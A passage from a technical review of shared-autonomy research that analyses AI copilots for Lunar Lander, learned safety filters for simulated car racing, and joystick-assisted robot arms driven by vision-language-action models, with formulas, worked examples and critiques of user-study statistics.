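| None | 100% / 0% | 21% / 76% | 61% / 39% |
| Constant diffusion copilot | 93.3% / 0.3% | 75% / 3% | 92% / 0.7% |
| Penalty method, simple network | 100% / 0% | 58% / 4% | 76% / 8% |
| All-goals test, simple network | 99% / 0% | 83% / 0.7% | 96% / 0% |
| All-goals test, diffusion copilot (IDA) | 100% / 0% | 83% / 3.3% | 100% / 0% |

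The fairest comparison between the all-goals test and Tan and colleagues' penalty method uses a simple network for the all-goals test, so that both copilots have the same kind of network. In that comparison, the all-goals test had a success rate 25 percentage points higher than the penalty method with the noisy pilot and 20 points higher with the laggy one. However, it relies on an expert that has practised reaching every kind of goal. The penalty method needs no such expert, but it has to train with the pilot it will help.

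The constant copilot might have performed better with a different noise share. The researchers set it to 0.2, which they describe as the best setting from the 2023 work. But in that work, Yoneda and colleagues used 0.2 for pushing blocks and found that 0.4 worked best in Lunar Lander.

In a second simulation, called Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to touch targets that could appear anywhere within its reach. The expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none with the constant copilot, which acted at every step. The researchers suggest that the copilot couldn't infer the target's exact position from the pilot's commands. With the all-goals test added, the expert again hit 18.8 a minute, and the noisy pilot improved from 1.6 to 3.3. The copilot could therefore still help when it intervened only at steps that passed the test.

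In Lunar Lander, the copilot intervened more during the bursts of faulty commands than during expert flying. In one example, a pilot tried to fire the main engine while the lander was tipping over, and the copilot fired a side thruster to stop the rotation.

### Eight people with three kinds of control

Eight people with no previous experience, six men and two women, then flew the lander with a two-joystick controller. Each made 90 attempts alone, 90 with the constant copilot and 90 with IDA, in blocks of 30, without knowing which was active. Attempts timed out after 30 seconds.

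| Outcome | Alone | Constant copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed outside the flags | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

With the constant copilot, 28% of flights ended safely but without success, either in the wrong place or still in the air. IDA almost eliminated these failures, which fits the idea that people can find the flags if the copilot lets them steer. However, IDA's crash rate was more than twice the constant copilot's, with about one extra crash for every five extra successes.

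Participants also rated each kind of control from 1 to 5 for how easy the task was, how much in control they felt, and how much their inputs affected the lander's path. They rated IDA above the constant copilot on all three (p < 0.01). They rated IDA about the same as flying alone on the last question.

This is better evidence about intervention than the 2018 study provides, because both kinds of assistance used a diffusion copilot and the main difference was when it could act. But people may feel more in control because they succeed more often, and they succeeded far more often with IDA. The researchers list the three blocks in the same order for every sequence and don't mention varying it. If the order was fixed, IDA came last in each sequence and may have benefited from practice, though each person went through the sequence three times.

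They don't give an overall intervention rate for the human pilots either, but they report that interventions were most common just after the start, when the game gives the lander a random push, and near touchdown. In between, the pilots mostly flew the lander themselves.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* guarantees that IDA does at least as well as the pilot alone when the pilot is near-optimal, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot is very poor. The paper's abstract on the conference website claims that human performance is a lower bound for IDA in general, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for pilots between those extremes, who include most people.

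The copilot intervenes only when its action is better for every candidate goal. If the pilot's command is already the best action for their true goal, no other action can have a higher Q-value for that goal, so the copilot leaves the command alone. This holds only if the true goal is among the candidates and the expert's Q-values are correct.

For other pilots, the proof gives a weaker limit:

J(IDA) ≥ J(pilot) − βR[γ/(1 − γ)]² D

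J is the expected discounted total reward, β is a weighted intervention rate, R is the range of possible rewards at one step, and D measures how much the pilot's and copilot's choices differ. If R = 1, D = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the limit allows IDA to score about 980 below the pilot, although no two policies can differ by more than 100 here. The formula therefore guarantees nothing unless interventions are very rare or the pilot and copilot nearly always agree.

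The proof of the second promise has a gap. It treats every step without an intervention as one where the pilot's command is at least as good as the copilot's action for all goals. But a missing intervention shows only that the copilot's action was not better for every goal. In the three-pad example, the command to steer left goes through even if the pilot wants the right pad, for which the command is worth −20 and the copilot's action is worth 40. A very poor pilot who always heads for the wrong pad can therefore do much worse with IDA than the copilot would alone. The promise requires a pilot whose commands are bad for every goal, not just the true one.

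### Q-values that assume an expert takes over

Like the 2018 rule, the all-goals test relies on Q-values that assume expert flying after the current step. When only the user knows the goal, this assumption can lead to worse results even if the Q-values favor intervening for every possible goal.

Take the earlier drone at the edge of a landing pad, where descending at once has a Q-value of 5 and sliding sideways first has a Q-value of 8. Suppose the drone must land facing north or south after the slide, depending on the pilot's private goal. The right direction earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. An expert would land facing the right way, so the slide keeps its Q-value of 8 under both goals. If the pilot commands a descent and the copilot proposes the slide, the drone slides because the slide has the higher Q-value under both goals.

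Now the pilot has to land and chooses the wrong direction half the time. The copilot can't correct this, because no landing is better under both goals. The slide is therefore really worth −1, as it was under the 2018 rule, and this pilot would have been better off without the copilot. This result contradicts the broad claim in the conference abstract.

None of the simulated pilots had such a problem to a noticeable degree when IDA had the correct set of goals. That is encouraging, but there were only a few pilots and tasks.

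### Is unanimity a setting?

The researchers describe the all-goals test as free of hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose before training or use. The test has no tolerance to tune, and doubling all the rewards does not change its result. But requiring A = 1 is a choice. A designer could instead let the copilot intervene when its action is better for 90% of the goals, or for a simple majority, and would then have to find the best threshold by experiment. The diffusion copilot also still needs a setting for its noise share.

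Adding a goal to the list can only make a unanimous vote less likely, so a longer list gives the pilot more freedom but less assistance. With many goals, errors in the Q-values could also cause problems. If the expert's comparison were wrong for 1% of goals, independently of one another, the chance of getting every vote right would be 91% with nine goals and almost zero with 1,000. Errors for neighbouring goals are probably similar, which makes this less severe. In Reacher, increasing the number of possible goals from one to 1,000 reduced the laggy pilot's performance only slightly.

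### When the set of goals is unknown

IDA needs a list of candidate goals but not their probabilities. For a continuous range of goals, the researchers sample 1,000 of them, which takes about 3 milliseconds per decision, well under the 20 milliseconds available in Lunar Lander.

If the possible goals are unknown, the test can use "faux goals". In Reacher, the researchers treated each position the arm might reach next as a possible target, and compared the pilot's command with the copilot's action for a random sample of these positions. They also tried an expert trained on only five target positions, to see whether its Q-values would still be useful for targets elsewhere. The table gives targets hit per minute.

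| Pilot | Alone | IDA, correct goals | IDA, faux goals | IDA, expert trained on five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Noisy | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Laggy | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.8 |

Faux goals kept most of the benefit for the noisy pilot, though the expert may have done slightly worse. They suit a task like this one because every goal is a position. The drone pilot who breaks off to film an injured animal has a different kind of goal. If the list of candidate goals contains only landing sites, descending may serve all of them while the pilot is trying to hover. The copilot can then override a good command because the list omits the pilot's actual goal.

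### Giving likely goals more weight

The all-goals test ignores the pilot's earlier behaviour. Even if a pilot has flown towards the left pad for ten seconds, the test still blocks any correction that would not also help the pilot reach the right pad. The researchers suggest that a future version could use the pilot's behaviour to give likely goals more weight or remove unlikely ones.

BRACE, the copilot in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, already uses such probabilities to decide how much to blend its own action with the pilot's. Its developers compared it with IDA by having twelve people steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. The participants succeeded 72.1% of the time alone, 92.5% with IDA and 98.3% with BRACE, so IDA also helped people in a second task and a different laboratory. Part of BRACE's lead may have come from its display,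 which showed users the goal it had inferred and how much help it was giving.

The difference was larger in a simulated task where a robot arm had to put a cube into one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded 86% of the time and IDA 68%, below the 74% of a copilot based on the 2018 method. With three bins in different places, an action that helps with one will often be worse for another, so IDA may intervene too rarely to be much use. BRACE's developers didn't report how the simulated person did without help, so IDA may still have been an improvement. In a separate test with a two-jointed arm, they tuned a threshold for IDA's interventions, which suggests they think the method has settings to adjust.

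The all-goals test avoids a problem that comes with using probabilities. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) shows that the belief in Javdani and colleagues' method acts as an integrator. It keeps adding up past evidence, which can delay the response to a change of goal without limit. If each command towards the left pad doubles the odds that the pilot wants it, cancelling ten seconds of such commands takes ten seconds of equally strong evidence in the other direction.

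Removing unlikely goals from the vote would carry the same risk. Suppose the pilot in the three-pad example has been heading right for a while, and the copilot has dropped the left pad from the vote. The pilot then decides to land on the left pad and steers left. Steering right is better for reaching either of the remaining pads, so the copilot overrides the command. It keeps overriding similar commands until the pilot has pushed left for long enough to bring the left pad back into the vote.

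## The nearest safe action in simulated car racing

A safety filter monitors the pilot's commands and changes one only when it would lead towards a defined failure, such as leaving a racetrack. The filter doesn't infer the pilot's goal, so it can't get that goal wrong. Whether drivers want to overtake or save their tyres, they all want to stay on the track.

Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a filter of this kind for Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, and tested it with 83 people. They call it a human-centred safety filter because they want it to prevent failures without making drivers feel they have lost control of the car. Like the 2018 copilot, it discards actions whose learned value is too low and takes the remaining action nearest to the person's command.

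An earlier paper, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021), tested the nearest safe action on a 1:28-scale model car. Eighty times a second, a computer searched for a sequence of 60 inputs that would bring the car to a state known to be safe, favouring sequences whose first input was close to the driver's. When a person with a joystick deliberately missed corners and swerved at the wall, the filter kept the car on the track. That method needs equations for how the car and its tyres behave, whereas the filter in Assetto Corsa learns from trial and error.

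### A value set by the worst moment

The designers first define a failure set, the states that the car must never enter. In this case, the car fails if it leaves the track or hits another car. They then define a safety margin g(x), where x is the state. The margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller, and it is negative in the failure set. Being a metre from the edge of the track therefore counts as just as dangerous as being a metre from another car, though a driver might disagree.

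The current margin isn't enough to go on. A car that is 20 metres from the edge may already be going too fast to stay on the track. The safety value V(x) therefore looks ahead. It is the smallest margin that would ever occur if the car drove as safely as possible from now on. Q(x, u) is the same quantity if the car first takes action u:

Q(x, u) = min{g(x), V(x′)}, and V(x) = max Q(x, u)

where x′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions. If V(x) is negative, the car can no longer avoid a failure.

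This Q-value depends on the worst safety margin along a route, whereas all the earlier ones in this subject added up rewards. Suppose one route through a corner leaves margins of 6, 5, 1 and 6 metres at successive moments, and another leaves 3 metres throughout. Adding up the margins would favour the first route, 18 to 12, but comparing the worst margins favours the second, 3 metres to 1. A route with margins of 20, 20, −1 and 20 metres would total 59 even though it includes a crash. Its safety value can't exceed −1, however safe the driving is before or after the crash.

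### The decay limit

The filter carries out the action nearest to the driver's command among those that satisfy

Q(x, u) ≥ κV(x)

The decay limit κ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the fraction of the current safety value that must remain after the action.

Suppose κ is 0.95. If the safety value is 10, an action must keep it at 9.5 or above, so a command that lowers it to 9.9 passes. If the safety value is 1, an action must keep it at 0.95 or above, so the filter corrects a command that lowers it to 0.9. Both commands lower the value by 0.1, but that is a 1% drop from 10 and a 10% drop from 1. The driver therefore has a lot of freedom in the middle of an empty track and less as failure gets closer.

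In the user study, κ was 0.7, so both of these commands would pass. If the safety value started at 1, the filter would correct only a command that lowered it below 0.7.

The limit applies to each step, so its effect also depends on the number of steps per second. With κ = 0.95, a driver can use up about 40% of the safety value in one second at ten steps per second, and about 92% at 50 steps per second. Running the filter faster would require a higher κ to get the same behaviour.

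### The 2018 rule with a different zero

V(x) is the Q-value of the safest action, so this condition has the same form as the 2018 threshold, Q′(s̃, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s̃, a*), with κ in place of 1 − α. A decay limit of 0.95 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.05. The study's limit of 0.7 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.3, half the tolerance used for human players in Lunar Lander.

The 2018 rule measures value from the worst action available at that moment, so the copilot can override people when little is at stake. The safety filter measures value from failure, so if every possible action has a safety value between 9.9 and 10, all of them pass at κ = 0.95. Adding an action that would send the car into a wall doesn't change the filter's threshold for the other actions, whereas under the 2018 rule a disastrous option makes the copilot accept worse actions than it otherwise would.

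Tang and colleagues' simplest rule for medical treatments is even more similar, because it also takes a proportion of the whole value. Their rule doesn't work with negative values, but here values are negative only when it is too late to avoid failure.

Steering and pedals are continuous, so the filter can use ordinary distance to decide which action is nearest. A large left turn is closer to a small left turn than to any right turn, and the ties between actions in Lunar Lander no longer occur.

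Since every driver has the same failure set, the Q-values don't depend on the driver's goal, and the filter doesn't have to learn how commands relate to that goal. But the filter can only help drivers avoid failures. It won't correct a driver who takes a slow line through every corner, as long as the line is safe.

The safety filter also has an advantage over the copilots in the landing-pad examples. Both rely on values that assume good behaviour after the current step, but the filter can enforce this assumption. If the driver's next command would prevent the safe outcome, the filter changes that command too.

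### Why exact values would guarantee safety

The proof for exact values is short. Suppose the car can still avoid failure, so V(x) is at least 0. The safest action has a Q-value of V(x), which is at least κV(x), so at least one action always passes. Whichever action the filter then carries out, the next state satisfies

V(x′) ≥ Q(x, u) ≥ κV(x) ≥ 0

so the car can still avoid failure at the next step, and the same argument applies again.

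After t steps, the safety value is at least κᵗ times its starting value, so it may shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. Small losses can add up, as they can under the 2018 rule, but here they do no harm because the filter only has to keep the value from falling below zero.

Control engineers call a function with these properties a control barrier function. Its sign shows which states are safe, and in every safe state some action keeps its value from falling too quickly. Checking this condition normally requires equations of motion to calculate where each action leads. A Q-value already accounts for an action's consequences, so Oh, Lidard and colleagues can check the condition without those equations.

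The result applies only when the state and the action fully determine what happens next. An opponent who brakes for no visible reason violates this assumption. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) extends the proof to systems with unpredictable disturbances of limited size. This version of the filter evaluates each action by its safety value under the worst disturbance that could follow.

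### Braking early and braking at the last moment

The usual alternative is a last-resort filter. It lets every command through until one would make failure unavoidable, then ignores the driver and takes the safest action it can find. This guarantees safety if the values are exact, but d'Oleire Uquillas writes in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, an article for Princeton University, that such corrections can feel "abrupt and disempowering".

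*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes an intermediate method, the "smooth least restrictive" filter. It also waits until the car is at the boundary, but then takes the safe action closest to the command. Lidard and colleagues treat this filter as their own rule with κ = 0.

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at 30 metres per second and can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, so it needs 45 metres to stop. If the wall is 53 metres away, the car's safety value is the 8 metres it has to spare. The driver doesn't brake, and the filter acts ten times a second, so each step without braking uses up 3 metres of the spare distance. The table compares the braking that each filter would apply, as a share of the maximum.

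| Spare distance | Last-resort filter | κ = 0 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 20 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| 8 m | 0% | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| 5 m | 0% | 0% | 50% | 92% |
| 2 m | 100% | 33% | 80% | 97% |

The last-resort filter goes from no braking to full braking in a single step. The filter with κ = 0 isn't much gentler, because its one step of partial braking uses up all the remaining spare distance and it must brake fully from then on. At κ = 0.7, braking starts when the spare distance falls below 10 metres and builds up over about half a second, which gives a driver who notices it a little time to react. At κ = 0.95, the filter is already braking with 50 metres to spare, which a racing driver would probably not put up with.

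The smoother correction leaves the driver less freedom. A skilled driver who planned to brake hard with 4 metres to spare could do so with the last-resort filter, but the filter with κ = 0.7 would start braking before the driver did.

### What changes when the values are learned

Lidard and colleagues used reinforcement learning in the simulator to train a neural network to estimate Q. They acknowledge that the guarantees depend on the learned function being valid. It might not be, for several reasons.

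One is the discount factor. A standard training target for safety values is

y = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{g(x), max Q(x′, u′)}

where γ is just below 1. This makes learning more stable, but it mixes some of the present margin into an estimate that is supposed to record only the worst one. Suppose a car has a margin of 5 now and will keep it until an unavoidable crash with a margin of −1. The true safety value is −1 however far off the crash is. With γ = 0.99, the learned value of a crash k steps away would be 5 − 6 × 0.99ᵏ, which is positive once k reaches 19. The filter would then treat a doomed car as safe. With γ = 0.999, the same mistake occurs only when the crash is at least 183 steps away.

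Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) use this kind of target for a humanoid robot in *FAITH*. Because of the discount and the network's errors, they call the result "a learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate". The same description fits the racing filter.

Using the learned values to choose actions caused another problem. The rule is to take the acceptable action nearest the driver's command, but searching all combinations of steering and pedals for it gave poor safety, probably because the network had little experience of some combinations and overrated a few of them. The search tends to pick an overrated action when it is close to the driver's command, because its inflated value lets it pass as acceptable.

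The study's filter therefore considered only actions on the straight line between the driver's command and the safest action, which a separately trained fallback policy chose. It sampled 2,000 points on this line and took the passing point nearest the driver's command. If the values and the fallback policy were exact, this would still be safe, because the far end of the line would always pass. But the filter no longer finds the smallest possible correction. Suppose a driver is at full throttle and steering slightly left, and the safest action is to brake hard and steer right. Easing off the throttle might be enough, but the filter can't do that along the line without also turning the wheel to the right.

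The filter in the study is in effect a form of Dragan and Srinivasa's policy blending. It mixes the driver's command with the safest action, using only as much of the safest action as the mix needs to pass the test. That amount depends on the danger, not on confidence in a prediction of the driver's goal.

### Errors near the boundary

Early corrections may also make a filter less sensitive to errors in its safety estimates. A last-resort filter acts only when almost no safety margin is left, so a small overestimate can make it act too late. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated four-legged robot while a learned adversary pushed its body with up to 50 newtons of force. A trial counted as safe if every monitored corner of the body stayed at least 10 centimetres above the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot was safe 16% of the time without a filter, 38% with a last-resort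 filter and 100% with the nearest-action filter. The last-resort filter also kept switching between the two controllers, so the robot made little progress.

No person controlled that robot, and its ordinary controller just walked it towards a target. A driver who never brakes is a harder case. Suppose the learned value in the wall example is always 1 metre too high. At κ = 0.7, the filter brakes more and more firmly, but it lets the estimated spare distance shrink to almost nothing, so the true distance is almost 1 metre too short. The car hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. Early correction helps if the driver responds to it or if the errors vary from place to place, but it doesn't remove a constant bias.

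Zhang and colleagues allow for an extra safety margin, so that an action has to be somewhat better than barely safe. In the wall example, a margin of 1 metre would prevent the crash. But designers don't know in advance how large the errors will be, and too large a margin would cause the same constant braking as a high κ.

### When every action leads to failure

The rule also can't select an action once failure is unavoidable. If the safety value is −10 and κ is 0.95, an action needs a Q-value of at least −9.5, but the best action's Q-value is only −10. No action passes, even though some crashes are much worse than others.

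Zhang and colleagues handle this case by training a network to keep the change to the command small, with a heavy penalty for any predicted harm. The network approximates the nearest safe action if one exists; otherwise the penalty dominates, and the network tries to find the least harmful action. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot stayed on its feet and clear of a person after a light push. After a strong push, it fell away from the person instead of trying to keep its balance. In a simulated walking task, the robot was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it would have earned without the network's corrections.

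They also object that the nearest safe action can be a poor choice over a longer period, because it is chosen without regard to the task. The least braking that keeps a racing car safe now might leave it badly placed for the next corner. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by training the robot's controller with the filter on, so that it learns to propose actions that still work after correction. Human drivers can adapt similarly, but they need time with the filter.

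### Eighty-three drivers

Oh, Lidard and colleagues tested how people respond by dividing 83 drivers into three groups matched by experience. One group drove with the human-centred filter, one with a last-resort filter and one with no filter. Two groups had 29 drivers each and the third had 25. The group with no filter was a placebo group, whose instructions left open the possibility of help.

Each person drove for 5 minutes, then for 10 minutes in the assigned condition, then for another 5 minutes. Arrows on the screen showed drivers the filter's corrections, whereas the Lunar Lander players of 2018 had to infer corrections from the vehicle's movement alone.

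The researchers used driving data and questionnaires to measure robustness (how well the car avoided failures), agency, comfort and satisfaction. For comfort, they looked at jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and the smoothness of the control inputs. The table compares the human-centred filter with the other two conditions.

| Quality | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
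|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Better | No significant difference |
| Sense of agency | No significant loss | Stronger |
| Comfort | No significant loss | Better |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

The filter did not significantly change lap times or the number of collisions. Since a failure meant either a collision or leaving the track, the filter presumably improved robustness mostly by keeping cars on the track.

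The researchers used analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain, and then Tukey's test, which compares the groups in pairs and corrects for the number of comparisons. They mark significant results with asterisks but do not report standardised effect sizes, which would show how large each difference is relative to the variation between drivers. The study therefore gives good evidence that some differences exist, but much less evidence of how large they are.

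A finding of "no significant difference" is also weak evidence that two groups are the same here, because with fewer than 30 people in each group, a comparison will usually miss a true difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The human-centred filter could be moderately better or worse than the last-resort filter at preventing failures, or it could reduce drivers' sense of agency compared with no filter, and this study might not detect it.

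The questionnaire's predictability ratings were also unreliable. *Safety with Agency* reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to questions about the same quality agree. A value of 0.7 or more is usually considered acceptable, but the value for predictability was 0.175, so those questions can't have been measuring one thing. d'Oleire Uquillas mentions a trend towards higher ratings for trust, predictability and competence with the human-centred filter, but the predictability part of that trend means very little.

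### More interventions and a stronger sense of control

The human-centred filter changed the driver's command more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the time compared with 19.7%), but its changes were much smaller on average (0.184 compared with 0.305).

Tan and colleagues measure intrusiveness by counting interventions. By that measure, the human-centred filter was about one and a half times as intrusive as the last-resort filter, yet its drivers reported more control. This is the most direct evidence so far that the number of interventions is a poor guide to what people mind.

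If the two averages cover only the steps with an intervention, both filters made about the same total correction. The human-centred filter changed commands by 0.303 × 0.184 = 0.056 per step overall, and the last-resort filter by 0.197 × 0.305 = 0.060. Drivers seem to have preferred smaller, more frequent corrections. This agrees with Collier and colleagues' finding that larger deviations from a command go with a weaker sense of agency.

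People's ratings of how much control they had can also reflect how well the task went. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025), 66 people used a joystick to steer a small robot through a simulated maze, with and without a filter. The filter used exact equations for the robot's motion and had a formal safety guarantee, and nobody collided with anything while it was on. People also finished faster with it, even though the researchers excluded the time unassisted users lost to collisions. Participants agreed more strongly with the statement "The agent accurately followed my actions" when the filter was on. But the robot followed every command exactly when the filter was off, so their ratings evidently reflected how well the run went.

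This makes agency ratings hard to interpret when one system also performs much better, as IDA did. In the racing study, the two filters did not differ significantly in robustness or lap times, so better results are less likely to explain the difference in agency.

Each person in the racing study drove in only one condition, so nobody could say which of the two filters they preferred.

### Driving without the filter again

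Oh, Lidard and colleagues saw a tendency towards over-reliance in the final session among drivers who had just had help. Similarly, in the maze study, people who used the filter first were slower when they later steered without it than people who started without it. One participant said the filter made it possible to choose shorter, more aggressive routes. Choosing such routes is sensible with a filter, but the habit would be dangerous in a car without one.

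Gradual corrections could make this worse. A driver knows that something went wrong when the car suddenly brakes at full force, but may come to think of 20% braking applied slightly too early as how the car handles. The on-screen arrows should have reduced this confusion, though the study had no group that drove without them.

One remedy is to withdraw the help in stages. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, taught people to steer a simulated racing car while a computer controlled the speed. The computer also applied force to the steering wheel, so drivers could feel which way it was steering. One group had help that faded as their driving improved, one had full help throughout and one practised alone. The group with fading help ended up driving best and most consistently. In Srivastava and colleagues' racing study, by contrast, practising alone gave the largest improvement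 in lap times. A safety filter could fade in the same way by lowering κ from one session to the next, although in a real car κ would have to stop at 0 and the filter would have to stay on.

### From a simulator to a real car

The simulator had no motion feedback, so drivers saw the car brake and slide but didn't feel it. This matters most for the comfort results, since jerk is unpleasant mainly because the body feels it. The gap between the two filters could be wider in a real car, where a sudden full correction would throw the driver forward. Feeling the car start to slide would also warn drivers earlier, so they might need less help.

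Crashing in a simulator causes no injury or damage, so people may drive more aggressively there than they would in a real car. Safe crashes also make it possible to train the filter, which learns from failures. A real car can't leave the track thousands of times to train a neural network, so a filter for the road would have to learn mostly in simulation and then work with real tyres, rain and drivers who don't behave like simulated opponents.

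*Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a related filter can work on a full-size car. A person drifted an experimental electric vehicle around a closed course while the car imitated the grip of a slippery road. The filter allowed the slide but intervened when the car was about to spin. It used an explicit model of the vehicle and took less than 50 microseconds per decision. At times, it added about 5.5 radians of steering at the handwheel, most of a full turn, and cut the driver's torque. The experiment was a technical demonstration, not a user study, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary driver would accept a correction that large.

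## Robot arms guided by joystick or brain signals

A racing driver steers all the time, so a safety filter always has a command to compare with a safer one. Someone who controls a robot arm with brain signals, or with a joystick worked from the shoulder, gives fewer and less reliable commands. Robot arms can also now do much of a household task without commands. In several systems from 2025 and 2026, the arm therefore acts by default and the person corrects it.

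### Robots that take instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the grape in the drawer", into robot movements. Developers start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. The earlier training gives the model broad knowledge of objects and words, so it can attempt tasks nobody has demonstrated to it.

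The model predicts a short series of movements, called an action chunk, at a time. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then the model takes in new images and predicts the next one. A chunk may last only half a second.

Three of the systems below use π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistron* that the model succeeded in 47% of its real-robot trials in the RoboArena benchmark up to May 2026. They argue that VLA models often interpret the task correctly and reach the right object, but then fail at the moment of contact, for example by letting go too early.

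One remedy is to train the model further on particular tasks. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 90 minutes of demonstrations, after which it succeeded at nearly every step of three kitchen tasks. Song and colleagues worry that this turns a general model into a specialist. They leave π0.5 unchanged and ask a person to help when it is most likely to fail.

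### A command as evidence

With Assistron, the pilot speaks an instruction and the arm sets off by itself. A small second network estimates from the wrist camera whether the gripper is about to grasp or release something. If that seems likely and the VLA model is also about to open or close the gripper, the system suspends the gripper action and asks the pilot to take over, with a message on the screen and a signal through the joystick. The pilot can also step in at any time by moving the joystick. (Papers on these systems call the person's input an "intervention", which reverses the word's meaning for a copilot that changes commands.)

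While the pilot moves the joystick, the system combines the command with the model's own predictions by Bayes' rule:

p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) p(a)

Here a is an action and u is the pilot's command. The VLA model supplies p(a), the probability of each action given the images and the instruction. The other term, p(u | a), is the probability that a pilot who wanted action a would give command u. Song and colleagues assume that a command equals the wanted action plus random error with variance σ².

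If the model's predictions form a single bell curve with mean m and variance s², the resulting action is on average

(σ²m + s²u) / (σ² + s²)

Suppose the model predicts movement to the right at 2 centimetres a second, the pilot commands movement to the left at the same speed, and s² is 1. With σ² = 0.25, the arm moves left at 1.2 centimetres a second. With σ² = 4, it moves right at 1.2 centimetres a second. The designer can therefore give the pilot more control by choosing a smaller σ². In this simple case, the formula is policy blending in which the robot's share is σ²/(σ² + s²), so that share also shrinks when the robot's predictions are uncertain.

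Bayes' rule differs more from blending when the model has two good options. For example, suppose the arm can pass a box on either side, and the model assigns equal probability to moving left or right at 10 centimetres a second, each with a variance of 1. The pilot uses the joystick to command 3 centimetres a second to the left, and σ² is 9. Bayes' rule makes the left route about 400 times as likely as the right one, and the arm moves left at about 9.3 centimetres a second. If an equal blend used the rightward prediction instead, the arm would move right at 3.5 centimetres a second, perhaps into the box.

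π0.5 generates actions without listing their probabilities, so Assistron has to apply the rule indirectly. The model starts with random numbers at t = 0 and shifts them in small steps until they form an action at t = 1. At each step, Assistron adds a push towards the command. For each number in the action, the push is

g = [(1 − t)/t] × (u − â)/(r² + σ²), where r² = (1 − t)²/[(1 − t)² + t²]

and â is the current estimate of the finished action. Halfway through, r² is 0.5. With σ² = 0.5, the push then equals the gap between the command and the estimate, and with σ² = 4.5 it is a fifth of the gap. The formula includes approximations that make it fast enough for live control, so the result only approximates Bayes' rule.

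### Less effort but less trust

Song and colleagues tested Assistron with 17 able-bodied novices. Each person saw a picture of a tidied table and had seven minutes to make the real table match it. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and stand a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. The robot had no access to the picture. Everyone tried three methods in random order.

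| | Joystick alone | Spoken instructions alone | Assistron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of subtasks completed | 96.3% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Average time | 305.9 s | Always timed out | 324.5 s |

Assistron was slightly worse than the joystick on both measures, and its main benefit was reducing users' effort. People used the joystick for 41.7% of the time and spoke for another 14.8%, while the arm worked alone for the rest. Joystick use fell from 306 seconds to about 135, but Song and colleagues' claim that Assistron halves the time people spend in active control is true only if speaking doesn't count. Joystick use and speech together took about 183 seconds, a 40% reduction.

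Participants reported less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick alone (p < 0.001). They also rated it quicker, although it was slower on average. But they gave it lower scores for trust and on an item labelled "Wanted", which Song and colleagues interpret as a loss of direct agency.

The recordings include mistakes that could make a user trust the robot less. After picking up the pen, the arm stopped detecting the red cup and started to drop the pen in the wrong place, so the pilot had to guide it to the cup. Another time, the arm stayed at the open drawer after the pilot asked for the grape, and the pilot had to pull it away.

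Song and colleagues report that the slower people were with the joystick, the more time they saved with Assistron (r = 0.76). Much of this correlation is automatic, because the time saved is calculated partly from the joystick time. If people's times with the two methods were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would still be about 0.71.

A smaller experiment compared Bayes' rule, ordinary blending and the joystick alone on the drawer-and-grape task. Bayes' rule produced a significantly shorter arm path than either of the others. It was also significantly faster than the joystick alone, but Song and colleagues report no significant difference in time between Bayes' rule and blending.

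### Three ways to divide control

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS* (Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering), leave the VLA model's internal calculations alone and blend only its finished actions with the pilot's commands:

a = w a_VLA + (1 − w) aʰ

Here w is the robot's share of control, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. When the pilot gives no command, w is 1 and the robot works alone. They tested three rules for the times when the pilot does give one:

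- **Takeover:** w = 0, so the arm follows the pilot completely.
- **Equal blending:** w = 0.5.
- **Cosine:** w = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the command and the model's action.

Under the cosine rule, the robot's share of control is almost 100% when its direction matches the pilot's, 50% when the two are at right angles and almost zero when they are opposite. At 60 degrees, the robot still has 95%, so a pilot who pushes as strongly as the robot, but 60 degrees to one side of its course, turns the arm by only about 2 degrees. The pilot can therefore stop or reverse the arm easily, but gentle steering has almost no effect.

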